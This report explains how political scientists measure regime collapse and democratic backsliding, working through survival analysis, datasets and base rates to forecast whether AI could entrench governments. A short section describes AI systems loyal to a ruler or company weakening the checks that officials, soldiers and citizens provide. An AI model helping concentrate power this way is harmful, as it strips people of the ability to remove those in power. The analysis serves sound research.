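# Forecasting whether AI will entrench political power, using models of regime change

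## Background: how regimes end and why AI might matter

Political scientists who study regime change try to explain why some governments last for generations and others fall within months. They have catalogued the coups, revolutions, lost elections and invasions that ended governments after the Second World War, and they use these records to estimate how likely an autocracy is to fall, or a democracy to break down, in a given year. Those estimates are a starting point for forecasting whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could help autocrats stay in power or help elected leaders escape accountability to voters.

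An autocracy here is a country whose rulers came to power without winning a reasonably fair and competitive election, or won one and then limited the competition.

### Leaders, regimes and states

A leader is one person, while a regime is the group that holds power, along with the written and unwritten rules for who can belong to the group and who can become leader. A state is the territory and the institutions of government, such as ministries, courts, tax offices and an army. These institutions usually keep operating whoever is in charge.

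*Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz 2014) uses Iran to show why the distinction matters. Iran has been continuously autocratic since 1925, but under two regimes. The first, the monarchy of Reza Shah Pahlavi and then his son, ended with the 1979 revolution. A new elite of clergy and Revolutionary Guard officers, under a clerical Supreme Leader, then took over the same state. By 2014 this second regime had had two Supreme Leaders, Ruhollah Khomeini and Ali Khamenei.

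It now has a third, because a US-Israeli strike killed Khamenei on 28 February 2026 and his son Mojtaba succeeded him. Mojtaba has not appeared in public since the strike, but *Tehran Games* (Azizi 2026) describes him consolidating power, and in August he picked a former Revolutionary Guard commander to run the council in charge of national security. The killing had raised American and Israeli hopes that the regime would collapse. But four months after the strike, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that security officials and experts thought the Islamic Republic had survived, with new leaders who were more hard-line and more entrenched than the old ones.

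The case is not entirely clear, because researchers disagree about how much a regime can change internally before it counts as having ended. The analyst Reza Talebi, quoted in DW's *Iran after Khamenei* (2026), argues that power had been moving for decades from senior clerics to the security institutions and the Supreme Leader's own office. Geddes and colleagues ask whether the group from which leaders can come has changed markedly. By that test, the Islamic Republic appears to have survived, since the people now running it come from the old inner circle.

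An autocratic regime often survives the loss of its leader, as Egypt's did when Hosni Mubarak replaced the assassinated Anwar Sadat. Otherwise, democracy or a different autocracy may follow. Geddes and colleagues recorded the fate of 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. About 45 percent of leadership changes brought a change of regime, and fewer than a quarter brought democracy.

A forecaster who counts every dictator's fall as the end of a regime will think autocracies are about half as durable as they are. Counting only transitions to democracy makes them look about twice as durable as they are, because it leaves out cases in which one autocracy replaced another, such as the Iranian revolution. Regime collapse therefore means the end of an autocratic regime, whatever replaces it.

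### Kinds of autocracy

Autocracies differ in who controls policy, the choice of leader and the security forces. In a party regime, such as China, a ruling party controls them. In a monarchy, such as Saudi Arabia, a royal family does. In a military regime, the officers govern as an institution, so the general at the top has to keep other generals on his side. In a personalist regime, one man with a narrow circle around him has wide discretion over policy and appointments, as Muammar Qaddafi did in Libya.

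A dictator who is a military officer may lead either a military or a personalist regime. To decide which, Geddes and colleagues look at things like who controls the security services and whether the dictator has had other officers killed or jailed. If nobody can restrain him, they class the regime as personalist. Some regimes are mixtures, and a few fit none of the four types, such as South Africa before 1994, where leaders won competitive elections in which most of the population could not vote.

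Some types of regime tend to last much longer than others. Military regimes in the data failed at about 13 percent a year and monarchies at about 2 percent. A regime's type also affects what happens to its ruler after losing power. After leaving office, 69 percent of personalist leaders went into exile, went to prison or were killed by their successors, compared with 37 percent of leaders in party regimes, which gives personalist rulers a strong reason not to negotiate. Personalist regimes became steadily more common after 1946, and by 2010 they rivalled party regimes as the most common type.

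The type of regime also affects whether AI that protects a leader would protect the regime. Personalist regimes rarely outlive their leader, so a technology that protects the leader probably protects the regime too. In party regimes and monarchies, the regime's survival depends less on the leader's. A leader there might use AI to defeat rivals within the regime and gain ten more years in office without changing the regime's own chances of survival.

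### How democracies end

Some democracies end in a day, when soldiers or other armed men seize power, and the date is clear. Others end at the hands of an elected incumbent who censors the press, weakens the courts and changes the electoral rules until the opposition has little chance of winning. In these cases there may be no obvious date, so Geddes and colleagues choose the rule change or action that first made the country undemocratic, such as the arrest of opposition politicians.

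Much of the current evidence on the slower route comes from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. It draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. The experts rate hundreds of features of each country's politics, such as media censorship or the legislature's power to investigate the executive, and V-Dem combines the ratings into indices that run from 0 (least democratic) to 1 (most democratic).

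V-Dem's terms are useful because they distinguish a decline in democracy from its end. Autocratization is a substantial decline in democratic quality from any starting point, so an autocracy can autocratize by becoming harsher. In a democracy, this decline is usually called backsliding. Democratic breakdown occurs when a country no longer meets the minimum standard of democracy, which is roughly free and fair multiparty elections with adequate freedom of speech and association. Many countries backslide without reaching breakdown.

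The United States is currently in that position. Its score on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, which covers elections and checks on the executive, fell by 24 percent within a year, according to the V-Dem Institute's *Democratic Backsliding Reaches Western Democracies* (2026). *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) finds only six larger one-year drops anywhere since 2000. Five came from military coups, and the sixth came when Tunisia's president seized extra powers. Countries that became less democratic in recent decades typically took about ten years to fall as far. V-Dem still classes the United States as a democracy. The country's election scores did not change in 2025, but this is limited reassurance because V-Dem's experts reassess them only in years with a national election.

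Nord and colleagues count 92 autocracies and 87 democracies worldwide at the end of 2025. Some countries are so close to the dividing line that the number of autocracies could be anywhere from 84 to 105. Autocracies hold 74 percent of the world's people. Forty-four countries were becoming more autocratic and 18 were becoming more democratic.

The 44 autocratizing countries include autocracies that are becoming more autocratic as well as democracies in danger. The number of closed autocracies, which hold no multiparty elections for the top office, rose from 22 in 2019 to 35 in 2025. The number of autocratizing countries has fallen from a peak of 50 in 2021, but that isn't necessarily good news, because a country also leaves the list when it becomes a stable autocracy. Nord and colleagues give Russia and Türkiye as examples. Such cases are among the most relevant to entrenchment.

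Freedom House's ratings of political rights and civil liberties also show a decline. *The Growing Shadow of Autocracy* (2026) reports that global freedom fell in 2025 for the twentieth year in a row, with declines in 54 countries and improvements in 35. It lists coups and elected leaders' attacks on democratic institutions among the main causes of the decline over those two decades.

### Hazard, survival and censoring

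Counts of this kind describe the world at one moment, but forecasting requires the rate at which regimes end. The standard way to estimate that rate is survival analysis, the statistical methods medical researchers use to study how long patients live.

Suppose ten autocratic regimes take power in the same year, and a researcher follows them for five years.

| Year | In power at the start | Fell during the year | Hazard | Share of the original ten still in power |
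|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 20% | 80% |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 25% | 60% |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 0% | 60% |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 17% | 50% |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 20% | 40% |

The hazard is the chance that a regime ends this year, given that it has lasted until now. Two regimes fell in each of the first two years, but the hazard rose because only eight were left in the second year. The last column shows the survival function, which is the chance that a regime lasts beyond a given age. It is calculated by multiplying the chances of surviving each year up to that age, so the share left after two years is 0.80 × 0.75, or 60 percent.

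Four regimes were still in power when the researcher stopped watching. Each has lasted at least five years, but nobody knows how long it will last in total. Statisticians call such cases censored. Dropping them and averaging only the six regimes that fell gives 2.5 years, while treating all four as if they fell at the end of year five gives 3.5 years. Both averages are too low because they ignore some of what is known about the most durable regimes.

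A better method is to count every year in which a regime was at risk of falling. The class of ten gives 10 + 8 + 6 + 6 + 5 = 35 regime-years and six falls, or a hazard of about 17 percent a year. If that rate held steady, the average regime would last nearly six years. This estimate includes the four survivors' years without requiring a guess about when those regimes will end.

Real data have the same gap. The records of Geddes and colleagues stop in 2010, when the Islamic Republic of Iran was 31 years old. It is now 47, and how long it will last is still unknown. Long-lived autocracies matter most for a study of entrenchment, but their lifespans are also the most likely to be censored.

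Differences in the hazard that look modest become large over time. If the hazard stayed at 13 percent a year, the rate for military regimes, about 25 percent of regimes would survive ten years, compared with about 82 percent if it stayed at 2 percent, the rate for monarchies.

### Where AI comes in

Entrenchment is a lasting fall in the chance that anyone can remove those in power. A regime becomes more entrenched if its hazard, the yearly risk that it ends, drops from 4 percent to 2 percent and stays there. Long survival alone does not show entrenchment, because a quarter of military regimes would last ten years by luck at their ordinary hazard.

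Some writers on AI use a much stronger definition. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) defines the extreme case as a self-reinforcing order that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse, so its hazard of ending is at or near zero. The weaker definition is more useful for forecasting because it allows for degrees and historical data provide some evidence about it.

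We therefore need to estimate both whether AI could lower the yearly risk that autocracies fall and whether it could raise the yearly risk that democracies break down. The two risks concern different countries and have partly different causes, so AI could affect one without the other. If AI does both, more countries will become autocracies and fewer of those autocracies will end.

The main reason for concern is that rulers have always depended on many other people, and AI could reduce that dependence. Rulers need people to carry out orders, fight, inform on their neighbours and pay taxes, and any of these people may refuse. According to Stead and Hobbs, heads of state have relied on generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who could turn against them, and ordinary people have had some leverage because rulers needed their labour, military service and cooperation. AI systems that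 did this work reliably would weaken both checks. In a passage that the medical historian Magee quotes, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that today's autocracies are limited in how repressive they can be because they need people to carry out their orders, and that capable AI would remove this limit. Anthropic's written principles for its own model, Claude, are meant to restore some of it. As *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* recounts, they tell the model to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, and they compare this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters.

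This is a good argument for taking the possibility seriously, but it does not establish the size or even the direction of the effect. Stead and Hobbs also consider AI that helps an attacker overcome defenders and seize power. If the defenders are an autocratic government, that technology raises the risk that the regime ends. Nobody appears to have fitted a regime-survival model to AI adoption. The nearest statistical work is on digital repression, meaning government use of digital tools to censor, monitor or cut off citizens, and most of its evidence comes from technology much less capable than current AI.

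In V-Dem's records, autocratizing countries have outnumbered democratizing ones since 2012, a decade before the release of ChatGPT. Because this decline of democracy began without AI, and any effect of AI would come on top of it, the decline alone can't show how AI affects political regimes.

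## Defining the event to be forecast

Before forecasting whether AI will entrench a government, a forecaster has to decide what would count as the government surviving or falling. In 2026, for example, Iran's leader fell, but the regime survived. The forecaster has to choose the unit (such as the leader or the regime), the event, the countries to include, the time window and the source used to resolve the question.

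### Five choices

A forecast can be about a leader, a regime or a country. Countries rarely disappear, so a question about a country usually concerns its type of government, such as whether it will still be an autocracy in 2040, regardless of who runs it.

For an autocratic regime, the natural event to forecast is collapse. For a democracy, it could be a fall below the minimum standard for democracy, a drop of a given size on an index, or a specific act such as cancelling an election. Specific acts are the easiest to check. The forecasting platform Metaculus tracks 37 of them for the United States in 2025–2026, and 11 had happened by July 2026, according to Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), a report by political scientists who monitor American democracy. But such a list leaves out any tactic its compilers did not think of.

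The choice of countries matters because democracy declines more often in some kinds of country than in others. *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues) compared 2012 with 2022 and found a clear fall in V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index in 32 countries, a clear rise in 11, and no clear change in more than 100. Few of the 32 had been in the most democratic quarter of countries, so a rate calculated from every country is a poor estimate of the risk in a highly democratic country such as Denmark.

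The measured decline in democracy also depends on how countries are weighted. Nord and colleagues report that the world average on the Liberal Democracy Index is 10 percent below its 2012 peak if every country counts equally, and 30 percent below its 2003 peak if countries are weighted by population. Equal weighting suits forecasting how many governments will change, while population weighting suits forecasting how many people will live under autocracy.

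The length of the window can determine whether a trend appears. Knutsen and colleagues saw no obvious global trend in one-year changes, but many more countries showed clear declines over ten years. Small yearly losses can be within the margin of error and become visible only when they add up. The wording of the deadline also matters. Egypt had an elected president from mid-2012 to mid-2013, so "Will an elected president take office by the end of 2013?" and "Will an elected president be in office at the end of 2013?" have different answers.

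A question should name the dataset, variable and release that will be used to resolve it, especially if it runs for many years. V-Dem recalculates its whole dataset every year, including the scores for past years, so a country just below a threshold in one release may be just above it in the next. The question should also name a fallback in case the dataset is no longer updated. Polity, long a standard measure of democracy, stops in 2018, and the regime records of Geddes and colleagues stop in 2010.

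### What the main datasets record

Geddes and colleagues' Autocratic Regimes data are the usual source on regime collapse. Many researchers classify governments with V-Dem's Regimes of the World scale, which rates each country every year as a closed autocracy, electoral autocracy, electoral democracy or liberal democracy. An electoral autocracy holds multiparty elections that are not free and fair. A liberal democracy has free elections as well as strong courts, legislatures and civil liberties.

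The Episodes of Regime Transformation data use V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index to find periods of sustained change. Under the standard settings, an episode of autocratization starts when a country's score falls by at least 0.01 in a year, and it counts only if the total fall reaches 0.10. The Historical Regimes Data, by Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, cover democratic and autocratic regimes since 1789 and how each one ended. Powell and Thyne list attempted coups since 1950 and count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days.

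| Dataset | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Autocratic Regimes | Start, end and type of each autocratic regime, 1946–2010 | Gradual decline within democracies; very small countries; recent events |
| Regimes of the World | Each country's category in each year | Changes within a category, including one autocracy replacing another |
| Episodes of Regime Transformation | Sustained rises and falls in electoral democracy | Changes of ruler that leave the score alone; smaller declines |
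| Historical Regimes Data | Changes in the rules for choosing and keeping leaders, and their causes | Declines that leave those rules in place |
| Powell–Thyne coups | Failed and successful coup attempts | Revolutions, invasions and elections; whether a coup changed the regime |

"Regime change" has different meanings in these sources. In *Inexorable Force or Dying Wave?*, which simulates the rise and fall of democracy worldwide, Randahl (2025) uses the Historical Regimes definition and points out that it differs from a move between V-Dem's four categories. If one junta overthrows another and changes how the country chooses its leaders, the Historical Regimes Data record a new regime, though V-Dem's category may stay the same. The category can also change without a new regime, for example when an elected president slowly makes elections less fair.

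Categories also make some small changes look large. To count as an electoral democracy, a country must score above 0.5 on the Electoral Democracy Index and meet other conditions. A country that slips from 0.51 to 0.49 changes category, while one that falls from 0.85 to 0.60 may remain an electoral democracy. The Episodes data avoid this problem by measuring the size of the fall. But a forecaster may have to wait years to learn that an episode has begun, because early losses count only once the total is large enough.

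### One claim, four questions

Suppose that country X is an autocracy, and someone claims that AI will entrench its government by 2040. A forecaster writing at the start of 2027 could turn the claim into four questions:

- Leader: Will the person who leads X on 1 January 2027 still lead it on 31 December 2039?
- Regime: Will the regime in power on the first date have stayed in power without interruption until the second, in the judgement of three named specialists applying Geddes and colleagues' rules?
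- Country: Will V-Dem's 2040 release class X as a closed or electoral autocracy for 2039?
- Coup: Will X go the whole period without a successful coup on the Powell–Thyne list?

A "yes" to any of these could pass for the government's survival. Asked about three past cases, they give different answers.

| Question | Portugal, 1974–1976 | Egypt, 2011–2013 | Iran, 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same leader? | No | No | No |
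| Same regime? | No | No | Yes |
| Still an autocracy? | No | Yes | Yes |
| No successful coup? | No | No | Yes |

In Portugal, officers overthrew the dictatorship in 1974, and the reforms they began led to democracy. In Egypt, the army removed Hosni Mubarak after mass protests in 2011, handed power to an elected government, and then overthrew that government in 2013. Anyone who asked only whether Egypt would still be an autocracy at the end of 2013 would have got a "yes" and missed two changes of regime. (V-Dem has yet to publish its rating of Iran for 2026, but the answer is not in much doubt.)

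Whether Egypt's regime changed is open to argument. Randahl treats Mubarak's fall as a change of regime, but someone who thinks the army had held the real power since 1952 might say that the old regime only stepped back for a year. The words "without interruption" are meant to settle cases like this.

The answers to these questions also constrain one another. If the regime lasts, X will almost certainly still be an autocracy. So a forecaster who gives the regime a 60 percent chance of lasting should give X at least about a 60 percent chance of remaining an autocracy, and usually more, since a new autocracy could replace the old one.

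None of the four questions mentions AI, because nobody can observe what would have happened in X without it. A forecaster can answer each question twice, once assuming that X's police use AI surveillance nationwide by 2030 and once assuming that they don't. The difference between the two answers still wouldn't measure the effect of AI, because governments that buy such systems may already be stronger, or more frightened, than those that don't.

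### The dispute over expert ratings

The country question depends on ratings by V-Dem's experts, and political scientists disagree about how well those ratings track change over time. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Little and Meng compared expert ratings with more factual indicators, such as whether the ruling party lost an election. They found that ruling parties had lost elections at a fairly constant rate since the late 1990s. Winners' vote shares had, if anything, fallen, and leaders were not evading term limits more often. More journalists were in jail, but fewer were dying because of their work. They accept that countries such as Hungary and Venezuela have backslid, but found little evidence of a global decline over the previous decade.

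They offer two explanations for the gap between these facts and the experts' ratings. Leaders may have moved to subtler methods that factual indicators miss, or the experts may have become more pessimistic. The ratings depend on judgment, so an expert's mood can affect them. For example, one V-Dem question has experts rate on a five-point scale how free and fair an election was, and the top answer allows for some irregularities if they were "largely unintentional". Five to ten experts usually rate each item, and on most items a typical expert differs from the average by almost a point. V-Dem's statistical model can correct for an expert who is always harsh, but it assumes that each expert's harshness stays constant. If all the experts on a country become harsher in the same year, the model will show a decline even if none happened.

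Knutsen and colleagues, who include V-Dem's director at the time, concede that the model probably could not correct for this, but they doubt it has happened on a large scale. They argue that general pessimism should lower scores in almost every country, yet most countries' scores did not clearly change. In the countries that did decline, ratings of censorship and the repression of civil society fell more often than ratings of elections. Experts can also revise their old ratings, and pessimistic ones might lower them. But fewer than 1.4 percent of experts had revised any given variable since 2019, and the revisions did not tend to be pessimistic.

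These tests are best at detecting a bias that affects every country equally. But experts might become harsher mainly about countries whose troubles are in the news, which would produce the uneven pattern Knutsen and colleagues found. The low number of revisions is also weak evidence, since busy experts may not revisit old work.

Their criticism of the factual indicators is stronger. Even in a respected dataset on elections, two coders coding the same case agreed only 83 percent of the time on average. Little and Meng's index combines 12 indicators, but at least a quarter of them are missing for 43 percent of country-years. On several indicators, countries with very different levels of democracy receive the top score, so a country can become much less democratic before its score changes.

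A later experiment tested the pessimism theory more directly. Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, surveyed 334 V-Dem experts, 88 percent of whom thought that democracy had declined worldwide. Half of the experts, chosen at random, answered a question about global democracy before rating the trend in their own country. On a scale from 0 (large decline) to 1 (large improvement), their average rating was 0.31, compared with 0.35 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The same question did make experts gloomier about their country's restaurants, which the researchers had included as a comparison. The researchers take this as a sign that experts keep their views of global trends separate from their judgments about the subject they know best.

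The experiment makes a large bias less likely but does not rule out a modest one. The uncertainty range includes a drop of 0.11, and one extra question may have little effect on people who already read bad news about democracy every day. Little and Meng wrote in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* that they wanted to start a debate rather than settle the matter.

In forecasting entrenchment, the rate at which ruling parties lose elections deserves more weight than most discussions of backsliding give it, because it comes close to measuring whether people can remove those in power. But an incumbent who controls the media can win by a believable margin, so a steady rate of turnover could hide a change in how fair elections are. A long-range question is safer with two versions, one settled by expert ratings and the other by election results.

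### The United States in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the United States dropped out of V-Dem's liberal democracy category for the first time in over 50 years. Nord and colleagues found that the legislature's power to constrain the president declined most. Its score fell by a third in one year, to the lowest level in over a century, while election scores held steady. So on V-Dem's scale, a question asking whether the United States stopped being a liberal democracy in 2025 resolves yes, but one asking whether American democracy broke down resolves no.

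Bright Line Watch gives a more detailed timeline because it asks several hundred political scientists to rate American democracy from 0 to 100 a few times a year.

| Survey | Average expert rating |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | 67 |
| February 2025 | 55 |
| April 2025 | 53 |
| September 2025 | 54 |
| December 2025–January 2026 | 58 |
| February–March 2026 | 57 |
| July 2026 | 60 |

Nearly all of the fall came in the first months of Donald Trump's second term. V-Dem's single score for 2025 can't show this timing. A question about whether the rating would be below 55 would have resolved yes in April 2025 and no in July 2026.

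Expert ratings can change within a few days. The winter survey was still open on 3 January 2026, when American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Experts who answered before the raid gave an average rating of 60, and those who answered afterwards gave 56, according to Bright Line Watch's *The Persistence of Diminished Democracy in a Second Trump Presidency* (2026). The raid may have strengthened their worries about an unconstrained president, but some of the gap could be because different people answered before and after.

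The experts also disagree about what kind of political system the United States has. In July 2026, 55 percent told Bright Line Watch that it had free and fair elections with only moderate checks on power. Another 41 percent chose unfair elections with weak checks, a description close to V-Dem's electoral autocracy. A panel this divided could not clearly settle the question "Is the United States still a democracy?"

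The November 2026 midterm elections then provided factual evidence. The political scientist Frances Lee had predicted in September that voters would punish the president's party, as they normally do in midterms. She argues in *What the midterm showed about American democracy* (Sides and Lee, 2026) that they did, since turnout was the second-highest for a midterm in more than a century and redrawn districts failed to protect the party in power.

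This is good evidence that voters could still punish those in office, which matters most for entrenchment, but weaker evidence about the courts, prosecutors and other checks that help keep later elections fair. Freedom House's *US Democracy Tracker* (2026) rated only one of eight areas of American democracy as stable between July and October, with five under pressure and two of serious concern.

### Power outside the datasets

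Political scientists built these datasets to study governments, but AI might also concentrate power in a company. Stead and Hobbs describe a firm that can dictate terms to governments and industries because they depend on AI systems it controls. They note that Amazon, Microsoft and Google already control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Company leaders normally depend on boards and senior executives, much as rulers depend on generals, and AI systems loyal to those leaders could weaken that check too.

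A country in this position might keep holding free elections, and sitting presidents might still lose them. There would be no coup and no new regime, so most of the measures above would show a healthy democracy. V-Dem might pick up part of the problem, because its definition of electoral democracy requires elected officials to hold power in practice, and its experts rate how evenly rich and poor share political power. But none of the five datasets has an entry for the moment a company gains control.

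The same gap exists if a few people accumulate power inside an elected government, for instance because a president's office runs the AI systems that have replaced most of the civil service. A forecaster concerned about such outcomes needs separate questions, such as whether one company or office will control AI systems that the country's tax, police and military services could not replace within a year.

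## Finding the base rate

Once the question is settled, a forecaster can look up how often the event has happened before. This base rate is the forecast someone would make about a country knowing only what kind of country it is. The forecaster then adjusts it for any effect of AI, so a mistake in the base rate carries through to the final forecast.

### How often autocracies fall

The most useful recent figure is a hazard of about 3.8 percent a year. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) extends Geddes and colleagues' regime records to 2017 and counts 41 collapses between 2001 and 2017.

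The base rate excludes regimes that foreign armies overthrew, such as Saddam Hussein's in Iraq. Adding his regime and the Taliban government, which an American-led invasion overthrew in 2001, would raise the rate only to about 4 percent. The omission hardly matters for most countries, but anyone forecasting Iran in 2026 would have to add the risk from foreign attack separately.

If the hazard h stays the same every year, the chance that a regime falls within t years is 1 − (1 − h)^t. At 3.8 percent a year, that chance is about 32 percent over ten years (1 − 0.962^10) and about 54 percent over twenty. Multiplying 3.8 by twenty gives 76 percent, which is too high because a regime that has already fallen can't fall again. Half of regimes would fall within about 18 years, but a few very long-lived ones would raise the average to 1/h years, or about 26.

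With only 41 collapses to count, the true annual hazard could plausibly be anywhere from 2.7 to 5.2 percent, and the ten-year chance anywhere from 24 to 41 percent, even if collapses were independent of each other. The real uncertainty is larger because collapses come in clusters, as in 2011, when the regimes in Tunisia, Egypt and Libya all fell. So if AI cut the hazard by a quarter, from 3.8 to about 2.9 percent, another 17 years of data might not be enough to detect the change.

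### How they fall

Coups used to be the main danger to autocrats. According to Frantz and colleagues, coups ended about a third of the 198 autocratic regimes that fell between 1946 and 2000, and protests ended 16 percent. Of the regimes that fell from 2001 to 2017, coups ended only 9 percent and protests ended 23 percent, the same share as elections. Many of those elections took place amid mass protests, as in Guinea in 2010, so Frantz and colleagues conclude that protest is now the primary threat.

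But these are shares of all collapses, and the share due to protests can rise without protests becoming any more dangerous. If 3.8 percent of autocracies collapse each year and protests cause 23 percent of those collapses, protests end about 0.9 percent of autocracies a year. If autocracies before 2001 fell at 5.5 percent a year, protests, which then caused 16 percent of collapses, also ended about 0.9 percent a year. Protests would then be as dangerous as before, and their share would have grown only because coups became rarer.

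The coup share is also based on few cases. Nine percent of roughly 43 collapses is about four coups, so a handful of new ones would change it a lot. In the 2026 V-Dem report, Nord and colleagues describe a resurgence of coups in the Sahel, the belt of countries south of the Sahara, so forecasters today should probably assume a share higher than 9 percent. The coup share matters for forecasts about AI because a technology that helps the police break up protests may do little to stop a coup.

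### Did dictatorships become twice as durable?

A widely repeated statistic seems to show that technology has already entrenched autocrats. Frantz and colleagues write that between 1946 and 2000 the typical dictatorship stayed in power for about 10 years, and that the figure has since grown to almost 25. They made the same claim in the magazine *Foreign Affairs*, where they described 2000 as the year digital tools began to spread, and the news site Democracy Digest repeated it.

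The calculation behind the second figure must include dictatorships that began long before the digital age, such as China's (1949) and Saudi Arabia's (1927). The data stop in 2017, so a regime that took power after 2000 could have lasted 17 years at most, not 25.

A chart in the same paper makes a better test possible, because it gives start and end years for 89 autocracies that held power at some point between 2000 and 2017. Subtracting one from the other gives these medians:

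| Group | Number of regimes | Median time in power by 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Fell between 2000 and 2017 | 36 | 10–11 years |
| Still in power in 2017 | 53 | 31 years |
| All | 89 | 26 years |

The regimes that fell in this period had lasted about ten years, the same as the "typical" dictatorship before 2000. The figure rises to about 25 years only when the surviving regimes are included. The paper doesn't define "typical", so it is hard to be sure which regimes each figure covers. If the earlier figure mostly describes regimes that had already fallen, and the later one includes regimes still in power, much of the increase comes from comparing different sets of regimes, which is the censoring problem again.

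The new autocracies on the list do not look durable. Eighteen took power in 2001 or later, and ten of them had fallen by the end of 2017. Together they governed for about 92 years, which gives a hazard of about 11 percent a year, nearly three times the overall rate of 3.8 percent. The list also seems to leave out regimes that lasted a year or less, so the real figure is probably higher. Young regimes may always have been this fragile, so the higher rate doesn't show that digital tools failed to help them. But the overall rate is too low for a junta that took power last year.

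Even a fair comparison would probably show some increase, for reasons that have nothing to do with technology.

The simplest explanation for a rise in the average age of autocracies is that surviving regimes get older. Many autocracies began when their countries became independent, often in the 1960s or in 1991. The regimes of Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan, Tajikistan and Turkmenistan were all 9 years old in 2000 and 26 years old in 2017. Their age nearly tripled, but we can't tell from that whether their yearly risk of falling had changed.

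The overall hazard also depends on the mix of regimes, because military regimes fall far more often than monarchies. Suppose the two kinds are equally common and have hazards of 13 and 2 percent. The overall hazard is then 7.5 percent. If the military share falls to one regime in ten, the overall hazard drops to 3.1 percent, although neither kind of regime has become safer. A similar shift has happened since the 1970s, when generals ruled much of Latin America.

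Coups also became rarer, but too early for digital technology to be the cause. In *Population Age Structure and the Vulnerability of States to Coups d'État*, Cincotta (2023) compared successful coups during the Cold War (1970–1989) with those from 1995 to 2019. He found a steep one-time drop after the Cold War ended, in countries with young and old populations alike. He also found that coups are most common where the median age is about 20 or below. Since most countries' populations are ageing, he expects a slow further decline over the next two decades.

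The drop in coups could explain only part of the rise in the average life of a regime from 10 years to 25. If coups went from a third of collapses to 9 percent while every other route to collapse stayed as dangerous as before, the total hazard would fall by about a quarter, and the average life would rise to a little under 14 years.

So the jump from 10 to 25 years is poor evidence that technology entrenches autocrats. It would be more useful to compare the hazard before and after 2000 for regimes of the same age and type.

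### How often democracies decline and break down

A democracy usually declines before it breaks down, so the forecast needs two rates: how often democracies begin to decline, and how often a decline ends in breakdown. *How democracies prevail* (Boese, Edgell and colleagues, 2021) estimates both from the Episodes of Regime Transformation data. It counts a breakdown when a country becomes a closed autocracy, or when it becomes an electoral autocracy and then either holds an election under that regime or remains an electoral autocracy for five years.

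| | 1900–1992 | 1993–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Years in which a democracy was at risk of starting to decline | 2,186 | 2,188 |
| Declines that began | 37 | 59 |
| Yearly chance that a decline begins | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| Declines that had finished by 2019 | 37 | 47 |
| Finished declines that ended in breakdown | 29 (78%) | 36 (77%) |

At the more recent rate, a democracy has about a 24 percent chance of starting to decline within ten years.

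The paper also reports that new declines per calendar year rose from 0.4 to 2.27. That is more than a fivefold increase, but there are also far more democracies than there used to be. A forecaster needs the risk to any one democracy, which rose by about 60 percent.

The 77 percent figure applies only to countries that have already lost at least 0.10 on the Electoral Democracy Index. A democracy that lost 0.05 and then recovered isn't in the data. The figure therefore doesn't give the chance of breakdown for a country that slips by 0.03 this year, because many declines that small go no further.

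It also doesn't measure how quickly democracies break down. Between 1993 and 2019, declining democracies broke down 36 times in 298 country-years, or about 12 percent a year. Among all democracies, declining or not, the rate was about 1.4 percent a year, or roughly 14 percent over a decade.

More recent counts differ because they include different declines. Nord and Lindberg (2025), in a V-Dem policy brief, found that 40 of the 49 declines since 1994 with a known outcome had ended in breakdown, or 82 percent. Nord and colleagues give 54 percent for the declines still under way at the end of 2025, since 15 of the 28 countries that started as democracies had already broken down. The second figure is lower partly because those declines haven't finished. Eight of the 13 countries that were still democracies had joined the list only in 2024 or 2025.

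### Why most declines can end in breakdown and most can also reverse

*When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) gives a base rate that sounds much more hopeful. It counts "U-turns", in which a country starts to become more democratic again within five years of the end of a decline. Of the 204 finished episodes of autocratization since 1900, 98 (48 percent) were U-turns. Since the mid-1990s, 32 of 46 (about 70 percent) were.

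About 80 percent of declining democracies break down, yet most declines reverse. Both can be true because a country can break down and then recover. Of the 44 turnarounds that started in a democracy, 39 went through a breakdown first. Zambia, for example, became steadily less democratic after 2011. By 2021 the president, Edgar Lungu, seemed secure in an autocracy that still held elections, but he lost that year's election.

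By Nord and Lindberg's figures for the last three decades, about 80 of every 100 declining democracies break down. Democracy later returns in 54 percent of those, or about 43 countries, which leaves about 37 where it does not return, at least within the period they studied. For a forecast about entrenchment, 37 is a better starting point than 80, because a breakdown that voters undo within a few years has not entrenched anybody.

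One reason to treat the reversal figures with caution is that 40 episodes were still unfinished when Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues did their count. The total includes countries that recovered quickly but leaves out any that were still getting worse, even after fifteen years, so the 70 percent may be too high.

Many recoveries also do not last. *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) looks at countries that went from democracy to autocracy and back. Before 1994, about 82 percent of the restored democracies stayed at their restored level of democracy for at least five years. Since then, nearly 90 percent have failed to do so. The only two exceptions, Mali and Malawi, both stopped being democracies in the sixth year. Loyalists of the old government often remain in the courts and ministries, and the new leaders often like the powers their predecessors collected.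 Zambia's new president, Hakainde Hichilema, decriminalized criticism of the president and then began to obstruct the opposition himself.

They also note that in 36 of the 68 U-turns that restored a country's earlier score, the country was not a democracy at the start or the end. An autocracy that became harsher and then relaxed again counts as one of these, though it is not a democratic recovery.

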